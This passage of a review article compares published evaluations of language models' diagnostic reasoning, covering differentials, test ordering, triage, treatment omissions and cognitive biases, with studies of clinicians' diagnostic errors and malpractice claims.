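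GPT-5 orders too many tests at this step, and its work-ups cost 78% more than the physicians'. The Express Tribune reports that MAI-DxO's work-ups cost less than doctors', but this is true only of the versions with a budget. Without one, the system's work-ups cost about $700 more per case than the physicians'. A tight budget cut the system's spending by three-quarters and its accuracy by only 3.6 points, so much of the testing seems to have contributed very little. The national estimate of clinicians' errors excludes unnecessary tests, so it provides no comparable figure for ordinary practice.

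The comparison with physicians needs some care because, as Antipov points out, the participants worked in general practice, hospital medicine and emergency medicine, and each worked alone. Microsoft did not test specialists or teams, who usually take over cases as strange as these. The physicians also diagnosed only 46.8% of the emergency cases correctly, a far higher miss rate than Newman-Toker and colleagues give for strokes and heart attacks. Either the cases were unusually hard or working through a text window hurt the physicians' performance, and I would guess both.

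The simulation also leaves out some of the difficulty of real history-taking. The simulated patient never gives a vague answer, and the model doesn't have to look at a scan. Every journal case contains a disease, so the only penalty for a system that always keeps looking for one is the cost of the extra tests. Microsoft plans to have emergency patients in Boston talk to MAI-DxO while they receive their usual care, and to compare its assessments with those of physicians.

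Models often don't ask questions unless a test invites them to. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) describes work by Maximin Lange of King's College London and colleagues on BODHI, a framework that makes models more willing to hedge and seek context. With BODHI, one model went from asking an appropriate clarifying question in less than 8% of cases to 97%, and another went from zero to about 74%. The models were evidently able to ask, but by default they answered anyway. A clinician who typed in only Carolyn's chest pain and normal test results might therefore get a fluent paragraph about reflux, when a question about her arm would have been more useful. Lange's group has so far tested BODHI only on vignettes.

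### Keeping the differential open

The best evidence on early differentials comes from Rao and colleagues, who tested 21 off-the-shelf models for a study in *JAMA Network Open* in April 2026. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Large language models (LLMs) performed poorly in navigating early clinical diagnostic uncertainty*, the study used 29 vignettes from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. For each vignette, the models answered a sequence of questions on the differential, tests, final diagnosis and treatment. They had to select every answer that applied, and medical students marked their selections against the Manual's key.

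The models did best on final diagnoses and worst on differential diagnoses, where all 21 failed more than 80% of the questions. Rao and colleagues write that models "collapse prematurely onto single answers", whereas clinicians consider several possibilities and refine them as findings come in. Marc Succi, one of the researchers, told Managed Healthcare Executive that this kind of gap matters in real care. Models built for step-by-step reasoning did only slightly better than the others.

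The failure rate above 80% is based on a strict measure, under which a model fails a question unless its answer is fully correct. If a question lists eight diseases and a model judges each one correctly 80% of the time, independently of the rest, it will get all eight right on only 0.8⁸, or 17%, of questions and fail the other 83%. A question about the final diagnosis presumably has a single right answer, which makes a fully correct response much easier, so part of the gap between the two steps may come from the question format.

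The study's other score supports this reading. It plots a model's results in five areas of reasoning as the corners of a pentagon and divides the pentagon's area by that of a reference pentagon. If the reference stands for full marks, and the five results in order are *a* to *e*, the score is

(*ab* + *bc* + *cd* + *de* + *ea*) / 5.

A model with 0.2 for differentials and full marks for everything else would score (0.2 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.2) / 5 = 0.68. The best model, Grok 4, scored 0.78, which requires at least 0.45 for differentials. The pentagon must therefore include credit for partly correct lists, and Grok 4 received a fair amount of it.

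So models rarely reproduce the Manual's whole list, but that doesn't mean they usually miss the disease that matters. An answer counts as a failure whether it includes an unnecessary disease or omits aortic dissection. The students also marked answers against a key, so the result doesn't show that clinicians would have done better on the same questions. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that, in emergency cases with little information, an OpenAI model was right or nearly right 67% of the time and physicians 55%.

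The two results can both be true, because a model can name a good first candidate early on and still give a poor list of alternatives. A clinician who already favours one diagnosis and wants to know what else it could be needs the list, which seems to be the weaker part of the model's answer.

2 Minute Medicine also reports that models failed more often on the differential diagnosis and treatment of young and middle-aged adults, and less often on children, except in the differential diagnosis. With 29 vignettes in total, each age group can contain only a few patients, so I would not draw conclusions from these differences yet.

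A model can also start with a good differential and then fail to revise it. DoNews describes a case from the Microsoft study in which a patient had been falling for months and had weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5, working alone, pursued a nerve disorder, ordered one test after another and ended with an explanation that combined several causes. MAI-DxO linked the bleeding gums and lost teeth to an earlier gastric bypass and a diet with almost no fruit, ordered a vitamin C blood test and diagnosed scurvy.

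GPT-5's mistake here looks a lot like the faulty synthesis that Graber and colleagues found in internists. Microsoft's researchers reviewed some of the cases and found that GPT-5 and the older model o3 sometimes followed a wrong first idea and did not correct it in time. The panel's contrarian doctor is meant to prevent this. The researchers gave no rate for the error, and MAI-DxO's 4.3-point advantage over plain GPT-5 doesn't measure how often the model fixed on a diagnosis too early, because the two systems differ in several ways. Experiments that plant a misleading suggestion measure this more directly.

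Reasoning ability probably matters more here than knowledge. *DxDirector* tested models on the whole diagnostic process in 22,901 cases of rare disease. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, was right in 33% of cases, and GPT-4o in 24%. The paper attributes the difference to reasoning, since the two models have similar medical knowledge. The gain is larger than the one Rao and colleagues found, perhaps because a full work-up gives a model more chances to make mistakes and to correct them.

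### What models leave out of a plan

A model can get the diagnosis right and still give advice that would hurt the patient. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured this using 100 real questions, across ten specialties, that primary care physicians had sent electronically to specialists at an academic medical centre. The cases kept the gaps and distractions that journal editors would have removed. Physicians also chose small alterations to the cases, which produced 1,000 variants, for a total of 1,100 tasks. The main analysis covers 28 recent models.

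The scoring starts with a separate list for each case of actions a physician might plausibly take. These can be tests, drugs at particular doses, procedures, advice or follow-up visits, and the average case has about 42. Specialists rated how far each action's benefit outweighs its harm on a modified version of the RAND/UCLA scale, a standard way of judging whether care is appropriate. Each action received three ratings on average. The modified scale also uses the World Health Organization's definitions of mild, moderate and severe harm.

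The ratings cover errors of omission and commission. The severity of an omission depends on the harm the patient would suffer without the action, and a recommendation counts as an error if its harm outweighs its benefit. On a scale like this, leaving out a scan for clots would be a severe omission for the woman with the painful, swollen thigh whose clinician sent her home with antibiotics, because an untreated clot can kill. Adding an unnecessary and risky operation to a plan that included the scan would be an error of commission.

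The worst of the 28 models made at least one potentially severe error in 22.6% of cases, and the best did so in about a third as many. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Wu and colleagues also scored a baseline plan that only reassured the patient, and it was more harmful than every model.

Recall and precision show the same pattern. Recall falls when a plan leaves out actions that the patient needs, and precision falls when it includes actions that the patient should not have. After weighting for severity, recall was lower than precision in all the models. Longer answers had better recall, which is why Wu and colleagues penalize length. Some omissions may therefore have more to do with the length of the answer than with medical knowledge. Asking for longer answers would recover some of the missing actions, but it would also give busy clinicians more to read and could include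 more bad advice.

The 80% figure may somewhat overstate the share of errors that were omissions. The specialists could rate only the actions on the list, which probably covered what a patient needs better than it covered every dangerous thing a model might propose. Some odd and harmful suggestions may therefore have gone uncounted, though it would take many of them to bring the share of omissions below half.

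NOHARM also allows a rough comparison with physicians, because generalists wrote plans for the same 100 cases as part of a randomized trial. Wu and colleagues sorted each group's harm by type of action and found broadly similar distributions. Counselling errors accounted for a larger share of the harm among physicians than among models, and diagnostic errors for a smaller share. The leading models produced less harm overall, so a model can have a larger share of diagnostic errors than physicians without making more of them.

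Hospitals cannot choose a model by its general test scores alone. Scores on benchmarks of general intelligence and medical knowledge explained about half of the variation in severe error rates across all the models, but only about 9% among the better half of them.

### Confidence, wording and invented facts

Some faults can appear at any step. Lange's group noticed that a model would give a fluent recommendation for a patient unlike any it had been validated on, with the same numerical confidence as for a textbook case. Lange told Managed Healthcare Executive that a thoughtful clinician would ask for more information first. He says the researchers kept seeing this pattern, but he gives no error rate for it. If the pattern is common, it makes a model less useful as a second opinion than an equal number of ordinary mistakes would, because a confidence score that is equally high for right and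 wrong answers cannot help settle a disagreement with a clinician.

The way someone writes up a case also affects the model's answer. Hager and colleagues reported in 2024 that the open models of the time could change their diagnosis when the same findings came in a different order. In NOHARM, Wu and colleagues found a related weakness in much newer models, whose scores fell when physicians slightly changed the cases. The weaker models lost proportionally more. Two clinicians who describe the same patient in different words may therefore get different advice without knowing it. The NOHARM result concerns phrasing and detail, though, so it doesn't prove that the order of findings still matters as much as it did in 2024.

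Language models also make things up, which researchers call hallucination. In a diagnosis, a model could invent a symptom, a normal result for a test that nobody performed, or a guideline. Lange warns that clinicians who use one model to check another may end up "cross-checking hallucinations rather than catching them".

NOHARM gives an indirect idea of how much harm invented facts cause. Dangerous recommendations based on invented facts are errors of commission, which make up less than a fifth of the severe errors, so such recommendations cannot be the main source of severe harm in these cases. But an invented fact can also cause an omission. A model that invents a normal scan result will not recommend a scan, and the benchmark would count this the same as simply failing to recommend one.

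### The same failures in the codes used for clinicians

The table lists these findings beside the two classifications of clinicians' errors by diagnostic step. Each percentage is the share of CRICO's diagnostic malpractice cases with a failure at that step, and one case can count at several steps.

| Step | DEER category | CRICO cases | What tests of models have found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to care | Access | 1% | Nothing, since every test begins with a patient who has already reached care |
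| History and examination | History; examination | 7% | Few clarifying questions by default, good questioning when the test requires it, and no physical examination |
| Drawing up a differential | Assessment (5A, right diagnosis not considered or considered late) | 34% | Lists that are not fully correct in more than 80% of questions, for all 21 models |
| Weighing the findings | Assessment (5C, too much weight on a competing diagnosis) | 26% | GPT-5 and o3 sometimes keep to a first idea; no rate |
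| Ordering tests | Testing (4A, needed test not ordered or ordered late) | 31% | Costlier testing by GPT-5 alone than by physicians; in NOHARM, a missing test counts as an omission |
| Interpreting tests | Testing (4H, misread scan or sample) | 23% | Very little, because someone else has usually turned the scan into words |
| Referral and follow-up | Referral; follow-up | 46% | Needed actions missing from written plans; nothing on whether anyone carries them out |

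The last two columns measure different things, so their figures can't be compared directly. CRICO starts with patients harmed by a wrong diagnosis and works back to the step that failed, whereas the model studies mostly give a failure rate for one task, whatever the final diagnosis. The table supports only the narrower claim that models have shown weaknesses in the differential and in weighing findings, where clinicians' reasoning also fails most.

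The clearest contrast is in ordering tests. Clinicians are sued for failing to order tests, while GPT-5, used on its own, orders many unnecessary ones. The settings may partly explain this difference. In the simulation, the only consequence of ordering a test is a higher bill, and the malpractice files contain few claims about unnecessary blood tests.

A better comparison would give clinicians and models the same patients and code every error in the same way. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* describes a design that partly does this. Ten physicians and an AI agent called MIRA worked through real hospital cases under identical conditions, and the reference data for each patient includes the tests and scans that clinicians requested in the first 24 hours, along with procedures and medicines. Researchers could use this data to see which tests the physicians and the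 agent left out. But the reference data records what the hospital's clinicians did, so a model would look correct for omitting a scan they forgot and wasteful for ordering it.

A model that receives a complete vignette cannot make some human errors. It cannot forget to order a test, lose the result or fail to follow it up, because the result is already in the text. Nor can it miss a swollen leg during an examination, because someone else has already examined the patient and described the leg. Vignettes also exclude swapped blood samples, missed appointments and patients who go home without hearing the diagnosis. These exclusions matter because lost results figured often in the serious cancer claims.

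A model used in a hospital would have many of the same failures, because it can use only the information that reaches the record. If a biopsy report reached the record but nobody opened it, the model might well be the first to detect the oversight. Vignettes can't test for this, because they show every result to every reader.

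## Whether models miss the same dangerous diseases as clinicians

Most serious malpractice claims over diagnosis concern vascular events, infections and cancers, which clinicians had often mistaken for something milder. Few tests of language models use such cases. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, lists eight studies that compared physicians with AI systems. Three used actors playing patients, two used a handful of edited vignettes and one used 302 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Only two included records of real emergency patients.

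A Google model included the right disease among its ten suggestions in 59.1% of the journal cases, compared with 44.4% for physicians working without it. But readers of such cases know that the obvious diagnosis is probably wrong, while a clinician seeing a tenth patient with back pain in one week has no such warning.

### Emergency patients at three points in their care

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of the Boston emergency department study, which covers 76 randomly selected patients. OpenAI's o1 and two senior internists read each record as it stood at three points and listed up to five diagnoses each time. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing their source. They counted a list as right if it contained the exact disease or something very close.

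| Point in care | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Assessment by the emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, the model diagnosed 51 patients correctly, one physician 42 and the other 38. By admission, the model led the better physician by only two patients. Michigan Public describes one patient with a clot in the lungs who got worse after treatment. The medical team suspected that the medicine was failing, but the model correctly suggested that the patient's lupus, an autoimmune disease, had inflamed the heart.

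This is better evidence than any vignette, but the two graders gave the same score only 54% of the time, and the physicians were specialists in internal rather than emergency medicine. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the task was to write a second-opinion list, which is different from making decisions in real time. The scores also pool all diseases, so they don't show how many of the 25 patients whom the model got wrong at triage had dangerous ones.

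Brodeur and colleagues studied dangerous diseases in a separate and much smaller experiment on 18 teaching cases. They used an earlier study's list of "cannot-miss" diagnoses for each case, which three senior internists had checked, and measured what share of these appeared in a differential based only on the triage information. The median for o1-preview, an early version of o1, was 92%, which was not significantly higher than for GPT-4, senior physicians or trainees. In about a quarter of the cases, o1-preview named no more than 62% of the listed diagnoses.

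The same model received full marks for its written reasoning in 78 of 80 responses, compared with 28 of 80 for senior physicians. This advantage evidently did not bring a comparable gain in naming dangerous diseases. However, eighteen cases are too few to rule out a moderate advantage, and the measure gives credit for naming a dangerous disease that could be present, whether or not the patient has it.

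Carolyn's clinician dismissed heart disease after a normal stress test. In a related case, about testing for poor blood flow to the heart, o1-preview estimated the probability of disease after the test much more accurately than the clinicians did. In the other four cases that involved estimating probabilities, it did only about as well as GPT-4.

### Chest pain, one test at a time

*Diagnosing Before the Answer* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 9,302 emergency visits to a Boston hospital by patients who had chest pain and were admitted. In a fifth of these visits, triage staff recorded a different complaint, such as breathlessness or weakness, and the chest pain appears only in later notes. These patients were slightly more likely than the rest to have a heart attack, a clot in the lungs or another time-critical disease (18.8% against 15.8%).

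The model being tested starts with the triage record and the patient's history. Wu, Yang and colleagues had to reconstruct this history from the discharge summary, using a language model to remove test results, diagnoses and treatments that nobody knew about when the patient arrived. The tested model then requests an examination, an EKG, blood tests or scans, one at a time. Each request has a price and returns the patient's recorded result. If the hospital never did the test, the model is still charged and is told only that there is no result. It has to name a diagnosis within 20 steps.

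Another language model grades the answer against the discharge diagnosis on a scale of one to five, and four or more counts as correct. A dangerous miss is a score of one or two for a patient with a heart attack, a clot in the lungs, an aortic dissection, a collapsed lung or fluid compressing the heart. The dangerous-miss rate depends less on the grader than accuracy does. Between a physician's grades and those from two versions of the automatic grader, accuracy varied by up to 12.5 percentage points and the dangerous-miss rate by only 2.2.

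The researchers tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 400 of the visits. In 139 of these, the patient had a time-critical disease, and each model missed between 24.5% and 45.3% of those cases. The most accurate model was right on about half of all visits but missed 30.2% of the time-critical cases. The researchers did not test the strongest commercial models, which would probably do better.

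The results by disease are more useful. The table pools all ten models.

| Discharge diagnosis | Visits | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Clot in the lungs | 40 | 74.8% |
| Heart attack, type without ST elevation on the EKG | 32 | 49.7% |
| Chest pain with no specific cause found | 56 | 48.9% |
| Pneumonia | 10 | 48.0% |
| Aortic dissection or aneurysm | 16 | 46.9% |
| Heart attack, type with ST elevation on the EKG | 40 | 45.0% |
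| Unstable angina (a narrowed heart artery that threatens a heart attack) | 24 | 33.3% |
| Muscle or chest-wall pain | 20 | 30.5% |

Models did best on clots in the lungs and fairly badly on heart attacks. Clinicians do better on heart attacks than on clots. In the national estimate, they miss 1.5% of heart attacks, about a fifth of clots, and over a third of aortic aneurysms and dissections. The percentages for models and clinicians aren't comparable, because a model can lose credit here for naming the wrong type of heart disease. That scoring doesn't fully explain the models' results on heart attacks, since about a third of the answers for patients with coronary disease received the lowest score.

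Models probably miss some heart attacks because of how they use tests for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. Troponin can take hours to rise, so hospitals repeat the test, but models that missed a heart attack typically looked at one result when three were available. Repeat testing may account for much of clinicians' very low miss rate for heart attacks. Showing the models the EKG tracing did not improve their accuracy on heart attacks with ST elevation, which stayed at 45.0%.

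Models' success in diagnosing clots depended on whether they ordered a CT angiogram, a scan that shows the blood vessels. They ordered it in 77% of visits involving clots and were right in 84% of those cases, compared with 44% when they did not order it. In some of the missed clots and aortic tears, the model excluded a heart attack after a normal troponin result and never requested the scan.

Poor choice of tests accounts for only some of the failures. In 45% of the visits that a model got badly wrong, it was wrong again when the researchers gave it the entire record. About 40% of these persistent errors came from over-diagnosis or from fixating on heart failure, an abnormal laboratory result or a problem in another organ. In the next largest group, the patient's pain had a clear cause but the model called it unexplained. Wu, Yang and colleagues describe a common pattern behind these errors,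 in which the model gives one striking finding more weight than the patient's history and the trend over time. This resembles the failure of judgement that is most common in claims against clinicians, although it may have a different cause in models.

Four emergency physicians in Hangzhou also worked through visits from the same set. On the 307 visits left after the researchers discarded careless submissions, the physicians missed 33.6% of the time-critical diseases, and five of nine models missed fewer. The physicians spent $613 a visit, while the most accurate model spent $105. These physicians are a poor benchmark for clinicians in general, because they read machine translations of American records and their individual miss rates ranged from 25.6% to 50.0%. The 307 visits also include only about 125 dangerous cases, split among the four physicians, which is too few to compare most diseases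 separately.

### Cases that clinicians got wrong

The most direct test is to give a model cases that a clinician has already misdiagnosed. Peng, Irimia and colleagues did this in *Can AI Catch What Clinicians Miss?*, using 12 models and 200 real and synthetic cases covering 20 commonly misdiagnosed diseases. Each model was given the case and the physician's wrong diagnosis, and asked whether it agreed. It scored only if it disagreed and proposed the correct diagnosis.

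Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected the most errors (49.5%), followed by Claude 3.5 (48.5%), and DeepSeek V3 corrected the fewest (20.0%). GPT-4o corrected 24.5%, replaced 59.0% of the wrong diagnoses with other wrong ones, and accepted the remaining 16.5%. It therefore rejected the wrong diagnosis in more than four out of five cases, which might be useful to a clinician who is willing to reopen the case, even when the model's alternative is also wrong.

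Most of the 12 models did well on appendicitis, multiple sclerosis and colorectal cancer, but nearly all struggled with aortic dissection, clots in the deep veins and prostate cancer. Aortic dissection is also among the diseases that clinicians miss most often, which is some evidence of a shared weakness. The evidence is thin because the 200 cases covered 20 diseases, an average of ten each, and newer models have since replaced all 12.

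A bigger flaw in the design is that the physician was wrong in every case. A model that disagreed with every diagnosis would seem good at catching errors in this test, but would raise mostly false alarms in a clinic, where most diagnoses are right. Peng and colleagues could have detected such a model by including correctly diagnosed patients.

Testing a model on closed malpractice claims would show whether it catches the errors that do most harm. The only published test of this kind seems to be MagMutual's informal *Case Study* (2024). The malpractice insurer used claims closed between 2020 and 2023 alleging that emergency physicians had missed or delayed a diagnosis. Its staff gave ChatGPT the ambulance and triage notes, vital signs, history and examination findings, and asked for a differential diagnosis and a list of tests. They then added the test results and asked whether to admit the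 patient.

MagMutual judged that ChatGPT's advice might have prevented 52% of the claims. The physician's care had been poor in two-thirds of these and good in the rest, so in about one claim in six the model might have caught something that a competent physician missed. These judgements came from one person who reviewed a small number of claims and already knew the outcome of each case, so the 52% is best treated as a reason to do a proper study.

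ChatGPT would not have prevented the other 48%. In some cases the disease was too rare or complex. In others the notes were incomplete or misleading, or the physician had overlooked something critical during the examination, so the model had the same faulty information. Dean Sittig of UTHealth similarly notes in *Malpractice Claims Involving AI Tools Are Emerging* that claims over missed emergency diagnoses often involve a failure to collect the right data or ask the right question.

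### Emergencies that models downgrade

A model can also harm patients by underestimating how urgently they need care. In February 2026, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai published *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, which tested OpenAI's consumer health product on 60 vignettes they had written, each in 16 versions. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of the emergencies, telling patients to see a doctor within a day or two when they needed to go to an emergency department immediately. Medical Economics reports that it handled textbook emergencies such as stroke correctly.

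The 52% comes from four of the 60 vignettes. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues examined the released data and found that only these four had immediate emergency care as their sole correct answer. Two described a severe asthma attack and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Each vignette had 16 versions, giving 64 responses, and 33 of these recommended care that was not urgent enough.

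The original prompts also demanded a single letter and forbade clarifying questions, and a spokesperson for OpenAI told Pulse that people don't normally use the product that way. Fraile Navarro's group gave the four vignettes to six other models and varied the format:

| Format | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|
| Original prompt, answer as a letter | 17% |
| Patient's own style, answer as a letter | 21% |
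| Patient's own style, free answer | 50% |

Every free-text answer graded as under-triage recommended same-day care, which the graders had to record as "within 24–48 hours". Part of the measured danger therefore comes from forcing advice into four categories. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, so they have not refuted the original result, but 52% is not a reliable estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies. Asthma and ketoacidosis are also not among the vascular events, infections and cancers that make up most serious claims.

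Headaches can be a symptom of dangerous diseases, including meningitis and subarachnoid haemorrhage, a stroke in which blood leaks over the surface of the brain. *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts* (Auger and Scott, 2026) simulated consultations for 33 kinds of headache and facial pain. A scripted doctor asked about up to 40 features, and the researchers controlled how many of the questions appeared in each transcript.

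With the full history, GPT-5.2 included the right disease in its differential 97.5% of the time. With only a fifth of the history, GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini still recognised every migraine and tension headache, but for both subarachnoid haemorrhage and meningitis, each model included the disease in at most half of the cases where the patient had it. GPT-5.2's differential averaged 5.3 diseases however much of the history it had, whereas a careful clinician would presumably consider more diseases when given so little information.

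The models' advice was worse than their diagnostic lists. When given incomplete histories, both models recommended against every lumbar puncture (a test of the fluid around the spine) that patients with a subarachnoid haemorrhage needed. GPT-5-mini recommended self-care or routine follow-up for up to 54.8% of patients with emergencies that threatened life or sight. The odds of an unsafe recommendation from GPT-5.2 were about three times as high for women as for men. The patients were artificial and rare headaches were heavily over-represented, so these rates would not apply in a clinic. No clinicians assessed the same transcripts, and some might well have missed a haemorrhage if given only a fifth of the history.

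### False alarms in the same tests

Claims data can't show how often clinicians raise false alarms, and several of the model tests can't show how often models do. Peng's cases include no correctly diagnosed patients. The chest-pain benchmark doesn't count a dangerous miss if the model lists the disease second, behind a wrong diagnosis, so a model could lower its count of misses by warning of dangerous diseases indiscriminately.

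Studies that checked for false alarms found them alongside the misses. ChatGPT Health was right on only 35% of the non-urgent vignettes, and Pulse reports that it told people to seek medical advice they didn't need. Auger and Scott found that both models often recommended MRI scans for young people with ordinary migraine and failed to recommend them for some patients with brain tumours. If a model were only too cautious or not cautious enough, a hospital could adjust it by changing the threshold for a warning. That won't help much if the model recommends a scan for a patient with migraine but not for one with a tumour, because it has ranked the two patients in the wrong order.

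Even a modest false-alarm rate can make most warnings wrong. About 162 in every 1,000 patients in the chest-pain collection had a time-critical disease. A model that missed 30.2% of them would catch 113. If it also warned about a fifth of the other 838 patients (a hypothetical rate), it would raise 168 false alarms, and about three in five of its warnings would be wrong.

### Cancers and other gaps

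Cancers are the largest group of diseases in the claims, but they have the least evidence on models. Peng's results for colorectal and prostate cancer come from only a few cases each, and Auger and Scott used simulated brain tumours. The studies of emergency care add little, because most claims over missed cancer come from outpatient clinics.

Research covers strokes and infections only a little better, and mostly without clinicians for comparison. However, ten physicians and the AI agent MIRA diagnosed the same 311 emergency cases across eight diseases. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* reports that MIRA was right in 87.8% of cases and the physicians in 78.1%. Because these scores combine all eight diseases, they can hide one on which the physicians did better.

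Spinal abscess is probably the most useful disease to test next, since clinicians miss more than half of cases at first. Tests built around chest pain and headache will seldom include it. Researchers would need to take a large set of ordinary patients with back pain, including a few with an abscess, and count how many patients without an abscess each model sent for an urgent scan.

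## Cognitive biases tested in clinicians and in models

Clinicians and models can miss the same disease for different reasons, and counting misses does not show these reasons. To measure a cognitive bias, a systematic tendency towards one kind of wrong answer, researchers change one feature of a case that should not affect the decision. In an invented example, 60% of clinicians order a scan when a symptom comes first in the notes and 40% when it comes last. The 20-percentage-point gap measures the effect of order, and researchers can calculate it without knowing which patients had the disease.

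A clinician who has read one version of a case will recognise the other, so researchers usually give the two versions to different groups. A model can answer both, because it starts each conversation afresh. For both, the changed feature has to be irrelevant to the correct answer, and the size of the gap between answers doesn't show how often the bias arises in practice. *Human AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models*, a summary of a 2026 editorial by Rodman and Zwaan, adds that vignettes are often designed to lure the reader into a predictable error. Decisions about real patients are better evidence of how biases affect care in a hospital, although researchers can't control which patients a physician has recently seen.

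### Recent patients and triage notes in real emergency departments

Availability bias is the tendency to think a disease more likely when an example comes easily to mind. Ly (2021), in *The Influence of the Availability Heuristic on Physicians in the Emergency Department*, looked for this bias in 416,720 visits for shortness of breath to 7,370 emergency physicians. The physicians all worked at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals, where patients cannot sue individual physicians for malpractice, so fear of a lawsuit should matter less than elsewhere. They tested for a clot in the lungs in 9.0% of the visits, using a blood test, a CT scan or both.

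Ly found that physicians' rate of testing breathless patients was 1.4 percentage points higher in the ten days after they had a patient with a clot than in the ten days before (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.3). Ly found no significant difference over the following 50 days. The study compared each physician with themselves, which removes differences in training and habit between physicians, and patients' recorded risk factors did not change after the clot.

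A general rise in caution is a less likely explanation because physicians who had just seen a collapsed lung did not test more for clots, and those who had just seen a clot did not order more thyroid tests or hand X-rays. The effect is small, about 14 extra patients tested per 1,000, and Ly could not tell whether those tests were wasteful. Since clinicians initially miss about a fifth of clots, a vivid memory may sometimes lead them to order a test the patient needs.

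The companion study concerns anchoring. A triage nurse records the reason for each visit, and the physician sees it before meeting the patient. In *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023) examined 108,019 visits to the same hospital system by patients who already had heart failure and were short of breath. The nurse's note mentioned heart failure in 4.1% of the visits and only shortness of breath in the rest.

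| After adjustment for the patients' recorded risks | Note mentions heart failure | Note does not |
|---|---|---|
| Tested for a clot in the lungs | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time to that test | 90 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Given a blood test for heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Clot diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Clot diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% |

Clots seem to have been about equally common in both groups, but physicians tested for them less often and later when the note mentioned heart failure. The evidence for this difference in testing is strong. The evidence that physicians also diagnosed clots later is much weaker, because before adjustment, emergency physicians diagnosed clots in only about two of the roughly 4,400 patients with "heart failure" in the note, compared with about eleven expected at the other group's rate.

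Which notes mentioned heart failure was not random either. Patients whose notes mentioned it had a longer history of heart failure and fewer signs of a clot, and some may have told both the nurse and the physician that their heart problems had returned. Ly and colleagues adjusted for the differences they could observe, and got similar results from a smaller matched sample. Responding to critics in *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?*, Ly and Song (2023) agreed that controlled experiments would help and that earlier research on anchoring had used numbers as anchors. The term's meaning had therefore already changed before anyone applied it to a language model.

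### Ten biases in GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro

Controlled experiments are easy to run on models. *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence* (Wang and Redelmeier, 2024) tested GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, both long since replaced, for ten biases known from research on physicians. *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025) describes the method. For each bias, Wang and Redelmeier wrote two versions of a short case with the same clinical facts, and each model answered both while playing 500 invented clinicians who differed in experience, specialty and location. The table gives four of GPT-4's results.

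| Feature changed | Response counted | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of lung cancer surgery given as survival, then as mortality | Recommends surgery | 75% | 12% |
| Coughing up blood mentioned first, then chronic lung disease first | Lists a clot in the lungs | 100% | 26% |
| Patient did badly, then patient did well | Calls the treatment inappropriate | 85% | 0% |
| Disease common, then disease rare | Works out the chance of disease correctly after a screening test | 94% | 93% |

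GPT-4 showed a strong bias in nine of the ten scenarios. Describing outcomes in terms of mortality instead of survival moved its recommendations by 63 points, compared with 34 points for physicians in earlier studies. The exception, in the last row, was the tendency to ignore how common a disease is when interpreting a test, which physicians often do and GPT-4 almost never did.

The result for symptom order is the most worrying for diagnosis, because a clot dropped off three-quarters of the lists when the same symptom came later in the text. However, the 500 clinicians were one model given 500 descriptions. The many runs make the percentages stable, but they do not amount to a survey of varied opinion. The comparison with physicians also used similar scenarios rather than identical ones.

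Gemini's errors differed from GPT-4's. It showed no framing effect for the surgery, and when a scenario included pressure to order a test, it became less likely to order one, whereas physicians tend to order the test. A clinician who corrected for GPT-4's biases would have made Gemini's advice worse.

### Whether reasoning models resist

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which might help them notice a misleading cue. *Artificial intelligence chain-of-thought reasoning in nuanced medical scenarios* tested models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google on ten scenarios and compared them with 2,507 physicians. One model mitigated six of the ten biases tested. Four persisted across the models: hindsight bias; the assumption that whatever followed a treatment was caused by it; a preference for one disease that explains everything; and the influence of an inferior extra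 option on the choice between two others.

The model that did best gave very rigid answers. The researchers measured this with Shannon entropy. If a model gives each possible recommendation with probability *p*, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*.

The entropy of a model's answers is 1 if they split evenly between surgery and no surgery, about 0.47 if they split nine to one, and 0 if they are all the same. A model that recommends surgery every time, however the question describes the risks, has a framing effect of zero. That is good if surgery is clearly right. On a close decision, where experienced physicians disagree, the same score may mean that the model also ignores relevant details. The models' answers differed significantly from the physicians' in all ten scenarios.

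Other experiments add a sentence suggesting a wrong answer to an exam question. In *Addressing cognitive bias in medical language models*, Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues (2024) built BiasMedQA from 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They added one of seven sentences to each question, stating for instance that most colleagues favour a certain wrong answer, that the patient is convinced of it, or that doctors most often diagnose it. All six models they tested became less accurate. The sentence about colleagues reduced accuracy the most on average, and GPT-4 lost less accuracy than most of the models.

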